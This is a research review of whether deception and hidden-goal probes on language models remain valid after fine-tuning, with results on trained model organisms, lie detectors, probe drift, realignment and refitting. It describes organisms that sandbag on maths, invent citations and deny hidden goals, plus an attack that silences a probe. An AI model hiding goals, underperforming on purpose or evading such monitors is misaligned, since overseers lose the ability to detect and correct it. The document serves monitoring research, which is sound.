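Nobody seems to have tested whether an out-of-range flag can predict when a probe for deception or hidden goals will fail. Such a test would compute a signal for each whole checkpoint, apply a cut-off chosen in advance, and compare the result with a frozen probe's performance on held-out training runs. Each related study lacks part of this. Shire and Kim scored flags against frozen probes, but their probes detect harmful prompts. Duan's predictor ranked some held-out updates well, but the benchmark contains no deception probes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* compares probe directions across training stages but does not measure whether a probe from one stage fails at another.

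There is good evidence that deception probes can do badly on models trained to lie. In most of this work, researchers fitted a new probe to each model, so the results show that refitting does not always fix the problem, but not how often a frozen probe fails. The same work also casts doubt on the labels, because some models trained to hide a goal may not believe they have one. A probe that detects no lie in those models may be right.

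### Lies by instruction and lies by training

Cooney and colleagues compared lies that a model is instructed to tell in its prompt with lies that come from its training. For instructed lies, they took trivia questions that a model answers correctly under a neutral prompt, then told it in the system prompt either to lie or to be honest. The test set has about 5,000 answers and 128 system prompts. They ran it on 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters.

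For trained lies, they built 13 model organisms from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters each. The organisms have seven kinds of hidden behaviour:

- avoiding answers that could increase animal suffering
- praising the work of Anthropic researchers uncritically
- inventing citations on AI safety
- promoting itself over other models
- assuming that the user is female
- assuming that the user is male
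- underperforming on maths questions asked in English

To make an organism, the researchers described the behaviour in a system prompt and collected the base model's responses. A second model edited these for consistency. The researchers then fine-tuned the base model on the edited responses without the system prompt. The organism discusses its behaviour in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, but denies it in its answer.

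Three of the four detectors need training. One follows the recipe of Apollo's 2025 probe. The Did-You-Lie probe reads the model's activations at the "yes" or "no" it gives when asked whether it lied in its last message. The unrelated-questions classifier uses the pattern in how strongly the model leans towards "yes" on 50 yes-or-no questions about other subjects. Cooney and colleagues fitted all three separately to each model and each organism, and set their thresholds to flag 1% of ordinary responses.

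The table gives medians. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo recipe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
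| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The fourth detector, a language model that reads the transcript and the chain of thought, reached 0.82 on trained lies. It had an advantage because the researchers kept only lies whose reasoning showed the hidden belief.

The figures for instructed lies differ slightly from the paper's separate results for the two Qwen base models, where the Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.93 and 0.88 and the unrelated-questions detector scored 0.76 and 0.80. Either way, the scores of all three detectors fall a lot.

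Part of the Apollo probe's loss of accuracy comes from its threshold. If it still flagged about 1% of honest answers, a balanced accuracy of 0.52 would mean that it caught only about 5% of the lies, even though its AUROC of 0.75 is well above chance. If the scores for lies and honest answers are normally distributed with equal spread, the best threshold at that AUROC would raise balanced accuracy only to about 0.68.

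Cooney and colleagues also checked whether training caused the losses. They gave an unmodified Qwen model the system prompts for the two gender organisms, so that it hid the same belief because it was instructed to. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on these instructed versions, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its drop on the trained organisms. The Apollo probe was already at chance without fine-tuning.

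The Apollo probe could not detect this kind of lie before any update, so the lie was already outside its validated range, and comparing checkpoints would not reveal that. The Did-You-Lie probe is a better candidate for a flag, but the control covers only one of the three families of organism and doesn't show what a frozen Did-You-Lie probe would have done.

### A better model can be harder to read

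On instructed lies, all four detectors tended to work better on more capable models. The rank correlation between their balanced accuracy and the model's score on a general capability index ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. But the individual results don't support the conclusion that a probe recipe will do at least as well on a developer's next release.

| Update | Apollo recipe | Did-You-Lie probe |
|---|---|---|
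| Qwen 3.5 27B to Qwen 3.6 27B | 0.95 → 0.84 | 0.93 → 0.88 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B to Qwen 3.6 35B | 0.88 → 0.87 | 0.88 → 0.86 |
| GLM-5 to GLM-5.1 | 0.94 → 0.91 | 0.90 → 0.89 |
| Kimi K2.5 to Kimi K2.6 | 0.89 → 0.84 | 0.78 → 0.73 |
| MiniMax-M2 to MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.72 → 0.83 | 0.74 → 0.84 |

The newer model has a higher capability score in every row, but both probes did worse in four of the five rows. Some of these changes are small enough to be chance. However, the Apollo recipe lost 11 points between two Qwen models of the same size, even though both probes were fitted again to each newer model with new thresholds.

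Parameter count is no better a predictor of how well a probe works. Within the Qwen 3.5 family, the Apollo recipe scored 0.89 at 4 billion parameters, 0.95 at 27 billion and 0.86 at 122 billion. On the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model, the Apollo recipe scored 0.95 and the Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.68, so the choice of recipe also has to be checked on each model.

### The signal was there for a better probe

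The signal can still be present when a new probe also fails, as it was in most of these organisms. Hollinsworth and colleagues took the seven organisms built on Qwen 3.6 27B, added an eighth, and trained their larger probes on much more varied data. They asked each organism about a hidden goal it had and about goals it did not have, then tested whether the probe could tell the false denials from the honest ones.

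AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight organisms. It was 0.81 and 0.83 on the two gender organisms and 0.63 on the one that underperforms at maths. The two studies used different questions and ways of choosing examples, so their scores are not directly comparable. But the gap is large enough to suggest that the Did-You-Lie recipe missed a signal that was present.

A much simpler method did about as well as the probe. After each denial, Hollinsworth and colleagues asked the model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probability of an admission with that of another denial. The median AUROC was 0.913, versus 0.908 for the probe. A developer who wants to check a probe after an update could easily use this method, although it might fail on a model trained to lie more consistently.

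These probes were also fitted separately to each organism, so the experiment shows that a good recipe can work on models with hidden goals. It does not test whether a probe fitted before the hidden goal was trained in would still work afterwards.

### When a silent probe is right

A model lies only if it believes the opposite of what it says. If a model learned to deny having a hidden goal without learning that it has one, its denial would be a mistake rather than a lie. A deception probe should then give the denial a low score, and a researcher who labelled the denial a lie would wrongly count that score as a miss.

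Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of earlier open-weight model organisms and found only limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to hide. The creators of three families had checked only that their models behaved as intended. One of those teams wrote that its models, trained to underperform unless given a password, probably don't think of themselves as underperforming. Models in other families might have learned a pattern of responses without knowing the secret behind it.

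The strongest earlier case was a set of model organisms trained to assume that the user is male or female. Cooney and colleagues tested them with tasks that depend on this assumption but don't ask about it. For example, the French translation of "Yesterday I went to the bakery" has a different verb ending if the speaker is female. An earlier organism trained to assume that the user is female assumed a male user 23% of the time. The new organisms behaved as intended in 60% of cases on Qwen 3.5 and 78% on Qwen 3.6. The maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions.

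Another weakness of many of the earlier organisms is that they were built on Llama-3.3-70B, the model that Apollo's probe was fitted to. Before any special training, 17.5% to 20% of this model's answers were false admissions of the AuditBench behaviours (the first four in the list above), compared with at most 2.5% for the two Qwen models. Answers this unreliable are a poor source of labels for a model's lies about itself.

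The maths organism is the hardest case to interpret. Cooney and colleagues describe its belief as carrying over well to new questions. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe reached an AUROC of only 0.63 on it, and they argue that the organism may not believe it has the hidden goal when it denies having it. When they put an example of the underperformance earlier in the conversation, AUROC rose to 0.93.

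That result fits their explanation but doesn't prove it. The example's text contains evidence that the model's denial is false, and their probe was trained mainly to find statements that contradict earlier text. It might have detected that contradiction without being able to detect a belief the model already had. The organism's written reasoning can't settle the matter either, because the researchers trained the model on it and it may not reflect what the model computes internally.

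If researchers explain each missed lie afterwards by saying that the model lacked the belief, no result can count against the probe. They therefore need to decide which denials are lies before they see the probe's scores, using evidence that the probe doesn't use. This biases the test toward lies that some method can already catch, because, as Cooney and colleagues point out, proving a hidden belief is itself a kind of lie detection.

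### One checkpoint, two answers

The eighth organism shows that a single checkpoint can be both inside and outside a probe's useful range. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained it to steer questions about computer chips towards a fictional cloud company, Bird Labs, but only when the system prompt describes the user as an enterprise customer. A penalty during training kept it close to the original model for users on the free tier.

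When the system prompt named an enterprise customer, the probe flagged 94% of the false denials at a 2% false-positive rate. When the prompt named a free-tier user, the probe flagged only 2% of the denials of the same goal, and AUROC fell from 0.997 to 0.75. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona shown to free-tier users may not believe it has the goal. If so, the probe's output matches the persona's belief, but the company would still have a misaligned model.

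A single yes-or-no flag for a checkpoint can't represent this. The weights are identical in both cases, so weight distance is too. Activation drift would depend on which system prompt the developer stored, and might be small if they stored only free-tier prompts.

### A changed belief is different from drifted coordinates

An update can reduce a truth or deception probe's AUROC without making the probe wrong. Suppose a probe separates lies from honest statements with an AUROC of 0.98, and fine-tuning then persuades the model that 30% of the supposed lies are true. The model now states these sincerely, so they score like other honest statements. Against the old labels, AUROC is

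0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.84

The drop of 0.14 would make the probe stale by Duan's standard, even though the probe reads every belief as well as before. Drifted coordinates can cause the same drop without any change in the model's beliefs. The table shows how a researcher could tell the two causes apart in the simplest cases.

| Test | Coordinates drifted | Belief changed |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen probe on affected statements, old labels | Fails | Fails |
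| Frozen probe on affected statements, labels from the new model's beliefs | Fails | Works |
| Frozen probe on unrelated statements | Fails | Works |
| Remedy | New probe or realignment | New labels |

CKA could flag the wrong one of these cases. It would not detect a rotation that ruins the probe. But it would fall if fine-tuning made the model represent false statements like true ones, because that changes how the prompts relate to one another, even though the probe still works.

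Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, provide the closest measurements of a changed belief. They fine-tuned models on invented documents, a common way to give a model organism a false belief or hidden behaviour. They compared the usual method, which trains the finished chat model directly, with "grafting", which trains the base model on the documents and adds the resulting weight change to the chat model. They then used truth probes fitted to the unmodified chat model to separate real things from fictional ones. These probes classify statements as true or false, which is related to detecting deception but not the same.

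The figures are AUROCs averaged over four organisms. Concealment training is a later stage that teaches the organism to hide its behaviour.

| Model | Unmodified | Direct, after documents | Direct, after concealment | Grafted, after documents | Grafted, after concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

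Training on the documents changed unrelated beliefs. The directly trained Qwen model gave the Tyrell Corporation, a company from the film *Blade Runner*, a 53% chance of being real, up from 3%. Some of the frozen probe's apparent errors may therefore be accurate readings of beliefs that the training changed.

Changed beliefs probably don't explain everything. When asked directly, both models became much worse at telling real things from well-known fiction. The gap between the probability of being real that they gave to real things and to fictional ones fell from 85 to 39 percentage points on Qwen and from 87 to 50 on Llama. Yet only Qwen's frozen probe lost much AUROC. If the probes followed what the models believed, Llama's should have lost more than it did. Either the probes were tracking something other than the belief behind the answers, or Qwen's coordinates also drifted.

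The same results suggest that simple flags can be unreliable. Both models had the same kind of training for the same four behaviours, but on average the Qwen probe would count as stale after training on the documents and the Llama probe would not. A flag based on the kind of training would treat both models alike. Further training did not always make a probe worse either, since the Qwen probe partly recovered during concealment training.

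### New data can look like a failed update

After an update, a developer will often test a deception probe on new examples, because the new model gives different responses and the old labels may no longer apply. If the probe's score drops, either the update or the new examples could be responsible.

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, show how much new examples can matter. Working with Anthropic researchers, they collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of open-weight models in 12 settings. In some settings, a model contradicted a fact it had stated correctly in a neutral conversation. In others, it pretended to be bad at chess or changed its answer to agree with the user. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to say whether they had lied, training on half of the lie types and testing on the rest.

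The detectors' AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie used in training, but was only about 0.70 to 0.75 on new types. Detectors trained on other lies could hardly detect deliberate underperformance. These detectors are fine-tuned models rather than activation probes, so the exact numbers may not carry over to probes. Still, AUROC can drop by more than 0.20 because the lies are different.

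Activation probes are also sensitive to the examples they are trained on. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 deception probes, varying the data, layer and tokens. The pair of instructions used to produce honest and deceptive examples explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer.

Such losses can occur even when the activations contain the information the probe needs. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* restricted the inputs of probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to a few of the main directions in which the training activations vary. On three held-out deception datasets, these probes performed nearly as well as probes trained on the test data. This is encouraging for probe design, but the model stayed the same, so the result doesn't show that the method keeps a probe accurate after a model update.

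To separate the two causes, a researcher can run both sets of examples through both checkpoints. This invented case shows why:

| Frozen probe's AUROC | Old checkpoint | New checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Old examples | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| New examples | 0.72 | 0.70 |

In the full table, the update accounts for 0.02 of the drop from 0.95 to 0.70, and the new examples account for 0.23. A developer who compared only the old and new probe reports would see the whole drop and blame the update. The full comparison needs examples whose labels hold for both models, such as statements that contradict something earlier in the same conversation.

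Wrong labels can hide a good probe too. If a share e of the labels in each group is wrong, and the errors have nothing to do with the probe's scores, a probe with a true AUROC of A will appear to have

0.5 + (1 − 2e) × (A − 0.5)

With 6% of labels wrong, a probe with a true AUROC of 0.98 would measure 0.92 and appear stale. Error rates this high are realistic. Hopkins and colleagues changed about 25% of their labels after a language model with access to the correct answers reviewed them. Under the same assumptions, even a perfect detector would have scored only 0.75 on the original labels. Many of the answers labeled as lies in Kumar's data were correct.

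### What a fair test would need

A fair test needs many separately trained versions of several models, including some versions that lie about a verified belief. Researchers would fit a probe and set its threshold on each original model, then freeze both. They would decide whether to flag each new version before measuring how well the probe works on it.

If a fine-tuning run supplies examples for choosing the cut-off, its other layers, merged copies and later checkpoints can't also serve as new tests. Some test runs should use a model size that wasn't used to set the cut-off, because the signals can change with size. For example, if every coordinate's average shifts by 0.3 standard deviations, the total shift is about 19 units in a model with 4,096 coordinates and 27 in one with 8,192.

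A test of the flags should set the cut-offs and define failure in advance. Failure could mean a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05, a fall of a preset size in the true-positive rate at the old threshold, or either one. Shire and Kim set a useful precedent, though not for their flag's cut-offs. They kept a registry of 137 entries, 107 of which contain a prediction, and reported all of them, including the failures.

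To verify each probe failure, the researchers would need to establish what the new model believes, score old and new examples on both checkpoints, and fit a new probe where the old one fails. They would also need control models that had similar training but have no hidden goal. Nutter and colleagues note that training a finished chat model on invented documents leaves traces that interpretability tools can detect. Without controls, a flag could appear to predict probe failure when it only detects how researchers built the model organisms. Grafted and directly trained model organisms with the same hidden behaviour would make useful pairs, since direct training reduced the performance of Qwen's frozen probe more than grafting did.

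The baseline for judging a flag is a rule that flags every fine-tune. That rule never misses a failure among fine-tunes, so a more elaborate flag can improve on it only by safely passing some fine-tunes. If 45 of 100 fine-tunes break the probe, and a flag catches 43 of those and passes 40 of the 55 harmless ones, the developer avoids 42 retests but misses two broken probes. That trade is worthwhile only if one missed failure is less bad than 21 retests, which may be true for a spam filter but is unlikely for a monitor meant to catch a model with a hidden goal.

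**Count runs.** A flag tested at ten layers of one fine-tune has had one test of whether it works on a new fine-tune, and refitting the probe five times doesn't make it five tests. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of catching every failure in n independent runs is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that a perfect result still allows at 95% confidence:

| Failing runs, all caught | Highest miss rate still possible |
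|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 13 | 21% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Even if all 13 of Cooney and colleagues' organisms broke a frozen probe and a flag caught every one, the flag might still miss a fifth of such failures. The true uncertainty would be larger, because the organisms share two closely related base models and one training method. A test with 59 failing runs would need about 130 fine-tunes if they broke the probe as often as Duan's did, or about 590 if only one in ten did.

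Some runs should also include an attempt to defeat the flag. Shire and Kim simulated an attacker who controls the update and wants a harmful-prompt probe to miss one category of harm. The attack succeeded for one of three categories, in three of five attempts, and neither the estimated-rate check nor the AUROC rule detected it. Stored harmful prompts with labels for all three categories did reveal the drop in detection, but the researchers added that check after seeing the results. Cooney and colleagues did not train their organisms against the detectors and recommend doing so next.

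## What should follow when a checkpoint is flagged?

When a checkpoint is flagged, the first step should be to measure how the frozen probe performs on it, because each repair fixes a different fault. Resetting the threshold restores the false-positive rate, while realignment or refitting can restore the ranking of harmful examples above harmless ones. Only labelled examples can confirm that the probe still detects what it should, even on checkpoints that aren't flagged.

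| Response, cheapest first | What it requires | What it can restore |
|---|---|---|
| Re-measure | Stored harmless prompts | Nothing, but it gives the current false-positive rate |
| Reset the threshold | The same prompts | The target false-positive rate |
| Realign | Unlabelled prompts, run through both checkpoints | The ranking |
| Refit | Labelled examples for the new checkpoint | The ranking and, with a new threshold, the false-positive rate |
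| Withdraw the probe | Another monitor, or a delayed release | Nothing, but nobody relies on a broken probe |

### Re-measuring the error rates

The developer scores the stored harmless prompts on the new checkpoint and counts how many reach the threshold T. This requires the prompts themselves, not just their old scores, and access to the new model's activations at the probe's layer.

A developer who also kept labelled harmful prompts can score them in the same run to find out whether a new threshold is enough or the probe needs realignment or refitting.

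### Resetting the threshold

The developer resets the threshold by applying the original rule for choosing T to the new scores. The probe's weights don't change. In the earlier example, if an update raises every score by 1, the reset moves T from 2.33 to 3.33, which restores both the 1% false-positive rate and the 75% true-positive rate.

Shire and Kim tested this on their nine first-phase cases. The average false-positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target with 1,000 stored prompts, and to between 0.96 and 1.02 times with fresh harmless prompts from the same source. None of the nine probes had failed open, but the reset also worked in simulations that lowered every score by a constant.

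The false-positive rate after a single reset can differ from these averages. With 1,000 prompts, its standard deviation is about 0.31 percentage points, so a developer aiming for 1% could easily get 0.7% or 1.3%. Using 5,000 prompts would reduce that to about 0.14 points.

Resetting the threshold doesn't necessarily restore the earlier detection rate. When Mistral-7B went from base to chat, detection on Aegis 2.0 doubled at the old threshold, but there were also many more false alarms. The reset brought detection down to 35.1%, slightly below the original 39.6%. On WildGuardMix, detection fell from 71.3% before the update to 62.6% after the reset. In the other seven cases, detection stayed close to its old level or above it.

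A reset can't repair a probe whose direction is wrong. In the earlier example, a reset after the 60° rotation would leave T unchanged.

The stored prompts must come from the population on which the developer first set T. According to Shire and Kim, the anonymous submission *The base case* found that harmless prompts from another population left the false-positive rate off target. The prompts must also all be harmless, because T depends on the ten or so highest scores. When Shire and Kim mixed ten high-scoring harmful prompts into a set of 1,000, the reset probe caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. A developer should therefore protect the stored set from tampering.

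### Why live traffic is a poor substitute

A developer without stored prompts might set the new threshold so that the probe flags the same share of live traffic as before. Shire and Kim found that this kept the false-positive rate between 0.98 and 1.09 times the target as long as the share of harmful prompts stayed the same.

Keeping the share of flagged traffic fixed fails when misuse increases. Suppose 1% of traffic is harmful, and the probe catches 75% of that and flags 1% of the rest, or about 1.7% of all traffic. If the harmful share then rises to 5%, a probe that still flags 1.7% of traffic can catch at most about a third of the harmful prompts. In Shire and Kim's version of this test, detection was between 21% and 32% after the harmful share rose from 1% to 5%.

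Another shortcut is to update the means and standard deviations that the probe uses to standardise activations. The result also depends on which prompts the developer uses. Shire and Kim fitted their probes on sets that were half harmful, so a typical harmless prompt was below the average. If the developer recomputes the average on mostly harmless traffic, that prompt will be close to the new average and its score will rise. In the earlier example, where harmless scores averaged 0 and harmful ones 3, the scores would rise by 1.5, and the probe would flag about 20% of harmless prompts.

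In Shire and Kim's tests, this repair produced false-positive rates of 4.7 to 24 times the target, which was worse than leaving the probe unchanged in eight of nine cases. Using the original fitting set instead, half of which was harmful, produced rates of 1.01 to 1.71 times the target.

### Realignment

To realign a probe, Duan runs the same unlabelled prompts through both checkpoints, which gives an old activation h and a new activation h′ for each prompt. Duan then fits a map A that brings each Ah′ close to its matching h, and scores Ah′ with the frozen probe. Duan fitted a separate map for each combination of model, update and layer, using prompts outside the test set.

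Duan counted a repair as successful if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or raised AUROC above 0.70. Of 216 test cases across three fine-tunes, 105 needed no repair, and realignment repaired the other 111. The repaired cases were 51 privacy probes, 27 harmfulness probes, 24 high-stakes probes and 9 refusal probes.

The success rule is lenient. A probe that fell from 0.95 to 0.85 would count as repaired at 0.90, even though a loss of 0.05 still makes it stale. But the reported results were much better than it required. Privacy probes had lost 0.13 to 0.15, and realignment brought them back to 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. Harmfulness probes reached 0.954 to 0.958, slightly above their original 0.951.

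Two controls showed that the map has to match the update. The probes did much worse with a random rotation, or with a map fitted after pairing each prompt's new activation with a different prompt's old one, than with no map at all. Dingeto also restored frozen probes with affine maps, though on much smaller models, which further supports realignment.

Shire and Kim point out that Duan doesn't specify how to fit the map, so they tried two common methods. A ridge map minimises

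Σ ‖h − (Ah′ + c)‖² + λ‖A‖_F²

where c is a constant vector and λ penalises large entries in A. A Procrustes map may only rotate or reflect the activations, after centring them. Shire and Kim fitted both on the stored harmless prompts and kept the old threshold. The table shows how often the false-positive rate was more than 1.5 times its target or less than two-thirds of it.

| Updates | Ridge map | Procrustes map |
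|---|---|---|
| First phase | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Second phase | 9 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| LoRA runs | 9 of 9 | 3 of 9 |

The two studies are compatible because they judged success differently. Duan tested whether realignment restored AUROC in probes that had gone stale. Shire and Kim's probes kept their AUROC both before and after realignment, so there was no lost ranking to repair. They mainly asked whether the old threshold still gave the right false-positive rate, which Duan did not report.

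Duan also found that no probe needed score calibration, but this is little evidence that thresholds can stay the same. Calibration that only shifts or stretches the scores can't change AUROC, so it could never have repaired a probe under Duan's rule. A developer who realigns a probe should still measure its false-positive rate and probably reset its threshold, preferably using harmless prompts that weren't used to fit the map, since the map fits the prompts it was built from unusually closely.

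A realigned probe is a new linear probe with the direction Aᵀw, by the same algebra that described an update's effect on the score, and it takes no more compute to run than the old one. With a ridge map, the developer would get the same probe by training a ridge regression on the new activations, using the old probe's scores in place of labels.

Fitting a map to reproduce the old probe's scores makes realignment easy, but the new probe also learns the old one's mistakes. This could be a particular problem for deception probes. If fine-tuning has changed what the model believes, the map will reproduce scores based on the model's old beliefs.

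The regression may also explain why the ridge map did worse at the old threshold. Regression predictions usually vary less than the values they predict. If realigned scores had 80% of the old spread, a threshold set for 1% false positives would give about 0.2%. A Procrustes map avoids this shrinkage because rotation preserves the activations' spread. However, Shire and Kim's predictions based on this idea had mixed results.

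Realignment can also fail to restore the ranking. According to Shire and Kim, the anonymous submission *Fighting the drift* found that realignment closed much of the gap to a refitted probe, but sometimes fell short or made the probe worse. Checking the repair therefore requires labelled examples, even though fitting the map doesn't.

### Refitting with labels

Refitting is the most direct way to repair a probe whose direction is wrong. The developer runs labelled examples through the new checkpoint, fits new weights, and sets a new threshold. According to Shire and Kim, Das and Fioretto found that probes for Qwen2.5-7B lost accuracy at most layers of its chat version, and therefore recommend retraining probes after fine-tuning.

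Duan's refitted probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, but refitting doesn't always work that well. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, reinforcement learning on coding tasks lowered a frozen probe's score from 0.864 to 0.714. When the probe was refitted at each checkpoint, its score fell to 0.792, so refitting recovered about half of the loss. That probe wasn't designed to detect misalignment, and the experiment can't establish how much of the remaining loss came from information disappearing.

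A refitted probe can also score perfectly in validation while measuring the wrong property. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) tested truth probes on one model under different instructions. The researchers fitted the probes on trials in which the model dealt with an ally and tested them on trials with a rival. Under one set of instructions, the frozen and refitted probes both scored 1.000 on validation trials with the ally, but on the rival trials the frozen probe's AUROC was 0.986 and the refitted probe's was 0.080.

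A likely reason is that the model told its ally the truth, so the refitted probe could learn what the model said instead of what was true. A developer who refits a deception probe should therefore test it in situations that differ from the fitting data, including some in which an honest-looking answer is false. Comparing the old and refitted probes on the same examples may also show whether the refitted one has learned something different.

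### What developers say about their own probes

Researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have published how they build and test probes. Kramár and colleagues train each probe on activations from the model it will monitor. They train probes from many random starting points, then use validation data to choose among them and set a threshold. Their threshold rule penalises false alarms more heavily than missed attacks. They deliberately made all their test sets different from the training and validation data.

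*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues on Anthropic's alignment blog, describes probes trained on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which try to obtain information about biological weapons. The researchers consider ordinary AUROC unreliable for judging a probe at low false-positive rates, so they measure the area under the curve for false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale that gives more weight to the low end. The same measure would suit retesting a probe after a model update.

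Cunningham and colleagues haven't tested their probes against attackers who target them directly, and they warn that a developer would need to do so before deployment. They give no procedure for refitting or revalidating a probe when the model changes. But their synthetic prompts should be reusable, because the labels don't depend on the model.

A clearer example of routine maintenance comes from computer security. Shire and Kim report that Berlin recalibrates a security detector at every release so that each threshold keeps its intended false-positive rate. He does this using the new version's scores on harmless examples, which is also how Shire and Kim reset a probe's threshold.

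### Withdrawing the probe

If a refitted probe still ranks examples poorly, or nobody can make reliable labels for the new checkpoint, the developer should stop relying on the probe. The developer could keep the old checkpoint in service while researchers work on a replacement probe, or have a language model read the conversations, since that doesn't depend on the monitored model's activations.

The cost of the second option depends on how the developer uses the probe. In one of Kramár and colleagues' systems, a probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Withdrawing the probe and sending everything to Flash would cost about 50 times as much and produce more weighted errors. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that using Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen inputs to Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet.

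A developer with such a two-stage system can't rely on the language model to catch harmful prompts that the probe misses. In Cunningham and colleagues' design, the system treats low-scoring prompts as harmless and never sends them to the language model. Until the probe is repaired, the developer should send all prompts to the language model, or at least lower the threshold so that many more prompts reach it.

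### Why an unflagged checkpoint still needs testing

Even a good flag misses some stale probes. The flag in the earlier example catches 90% of stale probes and passes 80% of working ones. Among 1,000 fine-tuned cases at Duan's failure rate, it would pass 487, and about 45 of those (9%) would be stale. Duan recommends revalidating probes after every fine-tune and spot-checking them after quantisation.

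Shire and Kim describe *Rankings survive, scales drift*, an anonymous 2026 submission about probes that predict a vision-language model's errors. The paper shows that no correction based only on unlabelled scores can be right for every update. For example, ten of 100 prompts might score high after each of two different updates. After the first update they are the ten harmful prompts, while after the second they are ten harmless prompts that have swapped scores with the harmful ones. The two lists of unlabelled scores are identical, but the probe works only after the first update.

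Secret labelled test prompts also exposed the updates that were designed to silence a probe and that Shire and Kim's label-free checks missed. The researchers held 47 to 99 such prompts for each category of harm. The prompts were better for detecting a loss than for measuring it, and the estimated loss was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual loss in only five of nine cases. They protect only the categories they cover, and they must stay secret to work.

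As few as 50 labelled prompts would show that a probe's detection rate had halved, but ruling out a drop of five percentage points will take several hundred.

The quickest labelled test for a deception probe uses statements that contradict something earlier in the transcript. Passing this test doesn't validate the probe for denials of a hidden goal. Testing it on those denials requires separate evidence of what the new checkpoint believes.
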